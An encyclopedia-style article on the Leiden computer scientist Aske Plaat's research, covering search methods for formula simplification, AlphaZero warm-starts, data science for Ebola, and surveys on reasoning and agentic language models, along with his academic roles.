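In *Why Local Search Excels in Expression Simplification*, Ruijl, Plaat and colleagues (2014) replaced the tree with local search, one of the simplest methods. The program starts with some order and makes a random change, such as swapping two variables. It keeps the new order if that leaves fewer operations, otherwise it goes back to the old one, and then it tries another change. Local search needs no constant *C* and treats the beginning and end of the order alike. The table gives the average number of operations left in four physics formulas.

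| Variables | Original formula | Most frequent variable first | MCTS, 10,000 tries | Local search, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 47,424 | 6,744 | 4,087 | 4,226 |
| 24 | 1,068,153 | 92,617 | 64,700 | 59,900 |
| 31 | 7,722,027 | 401,530 | 319,000 | 316,000 |
| 107 | 1,817,520 | Not tested | 165,000 | 150,000 |

Local search did slightly worse on the smallest formula and better on the other three, with a tenth of the tries. Simplifying the formula takes most of the time in either method, so local search was also about ten times faster. Its results varied more from run to run, which is an advantage if a computer can do several runs at once and keep the best.

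Local search can get stuck at an order that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. With enough tries, this did not happen on the 24-variable formula. After 1,000 tries, 27.5 per cent of runs had reached about 51,000 operations, while the rest seemed stuck near 62,000. After 100,000 tries, all of them had reached the lower figure, so improvements from the higher one were hard to find but did exist. Ruijl and colleagues also found that in a typical run on the 15-variable formula, about 30 per cent of possible swaps changed the number of operations by less than 1 per cent. In a standard route-planning problem with 100 cities, that share fell to 0.9 per cent near the best solution, which makes the best route much harder to find by small changes.

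The paper reports an overall speed-up of at least a factor of 24, but in its figures only the 31-variable formula reached that, with a factor of 26 in the best of four runs. The other three physics formulas reached factors between 12 and 20. Most of the reduction came from the older techniques. The usual rule had already reduced the computation for the 31-variable formula by a factor of 19, and local search improved on that rule by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in the three formulas with figures for both.

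The group continued to work on MCTS after Plaat took up the data science chair at Leiden in 2014. Between 2014 and 2018, Ali Mirsoleimani, Plaat, van den Herik and Vermaseren published a series of papers on running it on many processors at once, including work on a Go program with 240 threads. Processors that start at the same moment have the same statistics and tend to choose the same branch. A common solution, which the four analysed in 2017, is the virtual loss. A processor that enters a branch temporarily records a loss there, which makes the others less likely to choose that branch until the real result comes in.

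## Leiden University since 2014

Plaat moved to Leiden in 2014 as professor of data science. On 4 September that year the university opened the Leiden Centre of Data Science, which he co-founded. The centre is a network rather than a department. It connects computer scientists with researchers in fields such as astronomy, medicine and history who have more data than they can analyse by hand.

### The Ebola lecture

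Plaat gave his inaugural lecture, *Data Science and Ebola*, on 13 April 2015. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa had by then killed about 10,000 people. According to the World Health Organization, a shortage of reliable data had made the outbreak worse. Plaat described three problems facing doctors and aid workers and matched each with a branch of data science.

Ebola was difficult to diagnose because it at first resembles flu or malaria, and overstretched hospitals underreported cases. Researchers therefore had to combine data from several sources and check them against each other. To predict where the disease would spread, they needed ways to analyse very different kinds of data. The telephone company Orange, for example, released anonymised records from 150,000 mobile phones in Senegal. Analysts used them to map how people travelled, which helped the authorities decide where to put treatment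 centres. The search for drugs and vaccines required fast computers and algorithms, the field Plaat had worked in at MIT and in Amsterdam.

In the lecture, Plaat argued more convincingly for what data could do than for what they had already done. He said that improved models had changed forecasts by more than a factor of ten, but the forecasts he quoted do not show this. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control warned of up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and two months later its director no longer expected more than a million. Plaat also said that data science was helping to save many lives, but he did not estimate how many.

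### Leading the institute

Plaat was scientific director of the Leiden Institute of Advanced Computer Science (LIACS) from 2016 to 2023. Marcello Bonsangue succeeded him in January 2024. In the university's announcement, *Marcello Bonsangue new Scientific Director of the LIACS institute*, the dean, Jasper Knoester, thanked Plaat for guiding LIACS through eight years of "enormous growth".

Plaat also started SAILS (Society, Artificial Intelligence and Life Sciences), a university-wide research programme. In 2017 a consortium of researchers in Amsterdam, Leiden and Delft received 18.8 million euros from the Dutch research council NWO for ten years of work on quantum software. According to Leiden University, Plaat leads the consortium's work on quantum machine learning.

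### Learning by self-play

In his inaugural lecture, Plaat said he would look for common elements in random search, evolutionary algorithms and deep neural networks. He cited two recent papers on neural networks that choose moves in Go. Eleven months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules. By playing against itself, it reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).

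AlphaZero has a neural network that looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Search and learning then improve each other in a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs an MCTS search, with the network as a guide.
2. The network trains on these games. It learns to predict which moves the search preferred and who won.
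3. The program plays the next round of games with the improved network.

The network's estimate replaces the random games of basic MCTS. Its probabilities also enter the rule for selecting moves, which now picks the move *j* with the highest value of

$$Q_j + C\,P_j\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{n_j + 1}$$

Here *Q<sub>j</sub>* is the average result after the move and *P<sub>j</sub>* is the probability the network gives it. The other symbols mean the same as in UCT. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as most probable, but keeps returning to them only if they produce good results.

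At the start of training, the network's settings are random, so its move suggestions are useless. In *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020), Hui Wang, Mike Preuss and Plaat tried to get past this stage faster by using two older MCTS techniques for the first five of 100 training rounds. These were rollouts, the random games of basic MCTS, and RAVE, which gathers statistics faster. MCTS normally credits a game's result only to the move made in a given position, but RAVE also credits later moves in the same game, as if the program had made them straight away. AlphaGo's developers had written that RAVE brought no extra benefit once a network suggested the moves, but Wang, Preuss and Plaat suspected that this applied only to a well-trained network.

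They compared five warm-start versions with an ordinary AlphaZero-style program. The programs played Othello, Connect Four and Gobang (a game of lining up stones) on six-by-six boards. In each round, a program played 50 games against itself and went down the search tree 100 times per move. The researchers trained every version eight times, and each run took one to two days. The resulting 48 programs and a random player then played one another, with 20 games per pair.

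In Gobang the ordinary program averaged about −100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, and most of the warm-start versions averaged about 50. A player rated 150 points higher can expect to score about 70 per cent. All five warm-start versions also rated higher than the ordinary program in Connect Four. Four of them did in Othello, where rollouts alone made little difference. The version that combined both techniques and gradually handed over to the network did better than the ordinary program in all three games.

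Five rounds of help thus still made a difference after 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues called the gains moderate, and it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to full-sized games. They chose five rounds after one initial test because tuning that number would have taken too much computing time. They suggested that a warm start helps most in games with good fixed opening plans, which Othello lacks, but did not test this.

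### Planning, learning and two textbooks

AlphaZero has the rules of the game, so it can search by trying a move, seeing where it leads and taking it back. Researchers call this planning. A robot cannot undo dropping a cup, and often nobody can give it exact rules for what its actions will do, so it has to learn from what happens. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience to predict the effects of its actions, and then plans with this learned model. This can save many real-world trials, but small errors in the model add up when the program looks several steps ahead.

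Thomas Moerland worked with Plaat, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker on combining planning and learning. In 2018 they adapted AlphaZero from board games, which offer a fixed list of moves, to problems where an action can take any value in a range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They later wrote a survey of model-based reinforcement learning and, in 2022, *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The recent papers listed by Leiden University also describe simulators for charging electric cars and for whole economies, in which learning programs can practise without causing damage.

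Plaat began teaching the master's course Reinforcement Learning in 2020 and wrote two textbooks on the subject. *Learning to Play*, first published in November 2020, approaches it through games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2022, covers the field more broadly. Both books have websites with course material.

### Reasoning in steps

Language models had trouble with problems that take several steps. In one test question, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. A model that answers immediately has to produce 6 without writing out any steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out the steps first: 24 cookies per batch, 96 in total, 6 each. The user can do this by giving a few worked examples or by adding the instruction "Let's think step by step".

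In *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) reviewed the methods that followed from this idea. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final version in April 2026. On GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems like the one about Beth, chain-of-thought prompting had raised the score of the language model GPT-3 from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent. On another set, where GPT-3 already scored 70.3 per cent, it added only one point.

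The survey divides reasoning into three stages and sorts the methods by what they do at each.

| Stage | Main options |
|---|---|
| Generate steps | A person writes the prompt, it draws on an outside source, or the model writes it |
| Evaluate steps | The model checks itself, a tool such as a Python interpreter runs the steps, or another model judges them |
| Control the process | The model follows one chain, it produces several and the most common answer wins, or a search algorithm tries alternatives |

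Taking the most common of several answers typically raised the score by 10 to 20 percentage points over a single chain. The last option in the table is close to Plaat's old field. In Tree of Thoughts, an ordinary search program prompts the language model to propose next steps and rate how promising they are. If a line fails, the program goes back and tries another, much as a chess program does.

In July 2024, Plaat and colleagues concluded that the right prompts could get models to reflect on their answers and improve them. The more elaborate methods still relied on an outside program to direct the search, and models that could do all this themselves remained future work. Two months later, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering.

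The survey also describes several weaknesses. Models produce fluent but false statements, an early mistake can spoil every later step, and models do not always evaluate their own work accurately. It is also uncertain whether the written steps are faithful, meaning that they show how the model reached its answer. In one study the survey discusses, chain-of-thought prompting still helped when the reasoning contained invalid steps.

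### Looking inside a language model

Xi Chen wrote a master's thesis on this last question, supervised by Plaat and Niki van Stein. The three presented the resulting paper, *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2025), at the AI conference AAAI in January 2026. They studied two open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, which have 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). They used up to 1,000 GSM8K problems in two forms, one with three worked examples before the problem and one with the problem alone.

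As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret, because each number plays a part in many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that translate these numbers into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then ran a problem without examples, replaced 20 features with their values from the run with examples, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

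The transplant usually made the correct answer more probable in the larger model, but its effect in the smaller one was erratic and often harmful. In the larger model, features picked at random often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs, which suggests that the useful information is spread widely.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 describe what 50 features in each condition responded to, and tested how well these descriptions predicted the features' activity. A perfect description would score 1.

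| Model | Average score with worked examples | Average score without |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.056 | −0.013 |

Only the difference in the larger model was statistically significant, and even there the descriptions predicted very little.

Chen and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that the worked examples change the larger model's internal state in a way that favours the correct answer. They intervened only at the last piece of text in an early layer of the network, and did not trace how written steps lead to an answer. The prompts without chain-of-thought also contained no solved examples, so part of the effect may come from seeing solved problems rather than from the written steps. Both models are far smaller than the ones most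 people now use.

### From reasoning to acting

Mistakes in reasoning matter more when a model can act on them. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, reviewed research on such systems, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey that December. It sorts the field into three categories:

- **Reasoning** includes working in steps, reflecting on answers and looking up information.
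- **Acting** covers the use of tools and robots, for example by assistants for doctors or traders.
- **Interacting** covers several models together, whether they divide up a task or simulate a society.

Plaat and colleagues found that progress in one category helps the others. A model that can look up information makes better use of tools, and one that reflects on its answers works better with other models. They also saw a possible solution to the shortage of new training text. Agents produce new data as they act and interact, and developers can use these data to train better models, which make better agents. They call this a virtuous cycle, but it works only if people or programs check the data and filter out errors.

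The 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues has nearly the same diagram under the name "recursive self-improvement cycle". Its chapter on training with generated data covers bias, security, privacy, copyright and model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output get steadily worse.

The main risk named in the survey is that assistants take action in the real world. Plaat and his co-authors listed medical diagnosis, logistics and financial market analysis among the most important applications, and in all three a false statement can lead to a harmful decision. They nevertheless expected agentic models to benefit society.

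### Roles in 2026

Plaat is still professor of data science and heads the Reinforcement Learning Group at LIACS. LIACS's *Plaat, prof.dr. A* lists three courses for 2026–2027. He teaches Reinforcement Learning to master's students on his own and Databases to bachelor's students with Francesco Bariatti. The third, Agentic Large Language Models, is a new master's course with Max van Duijn, Michiel van der Meer and Niki van Stein, his co-authors on the textbook.

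His university profile lists 22 former doctoral candidates, including Hui Wang, whose 2021 thesis was titled *Searching by Learning*, and Ben Ruijl, who worked on simplifying formulas in the HEPGAME project. Others wrote about computers for small satellites, games for training airline pilots and archives of natural history collections.

Leiden University also lists Plaat as a board member of SIKS, the national research school for artificial intelligence, and of IPN, the Dutch platform for computer science, but gives no dates for either role. The same profile gives the correct end date for his directorship but still describes two projects whose funding ended in 2020 as active, so he may since have left either board. The quantum software grant runs until 2027.
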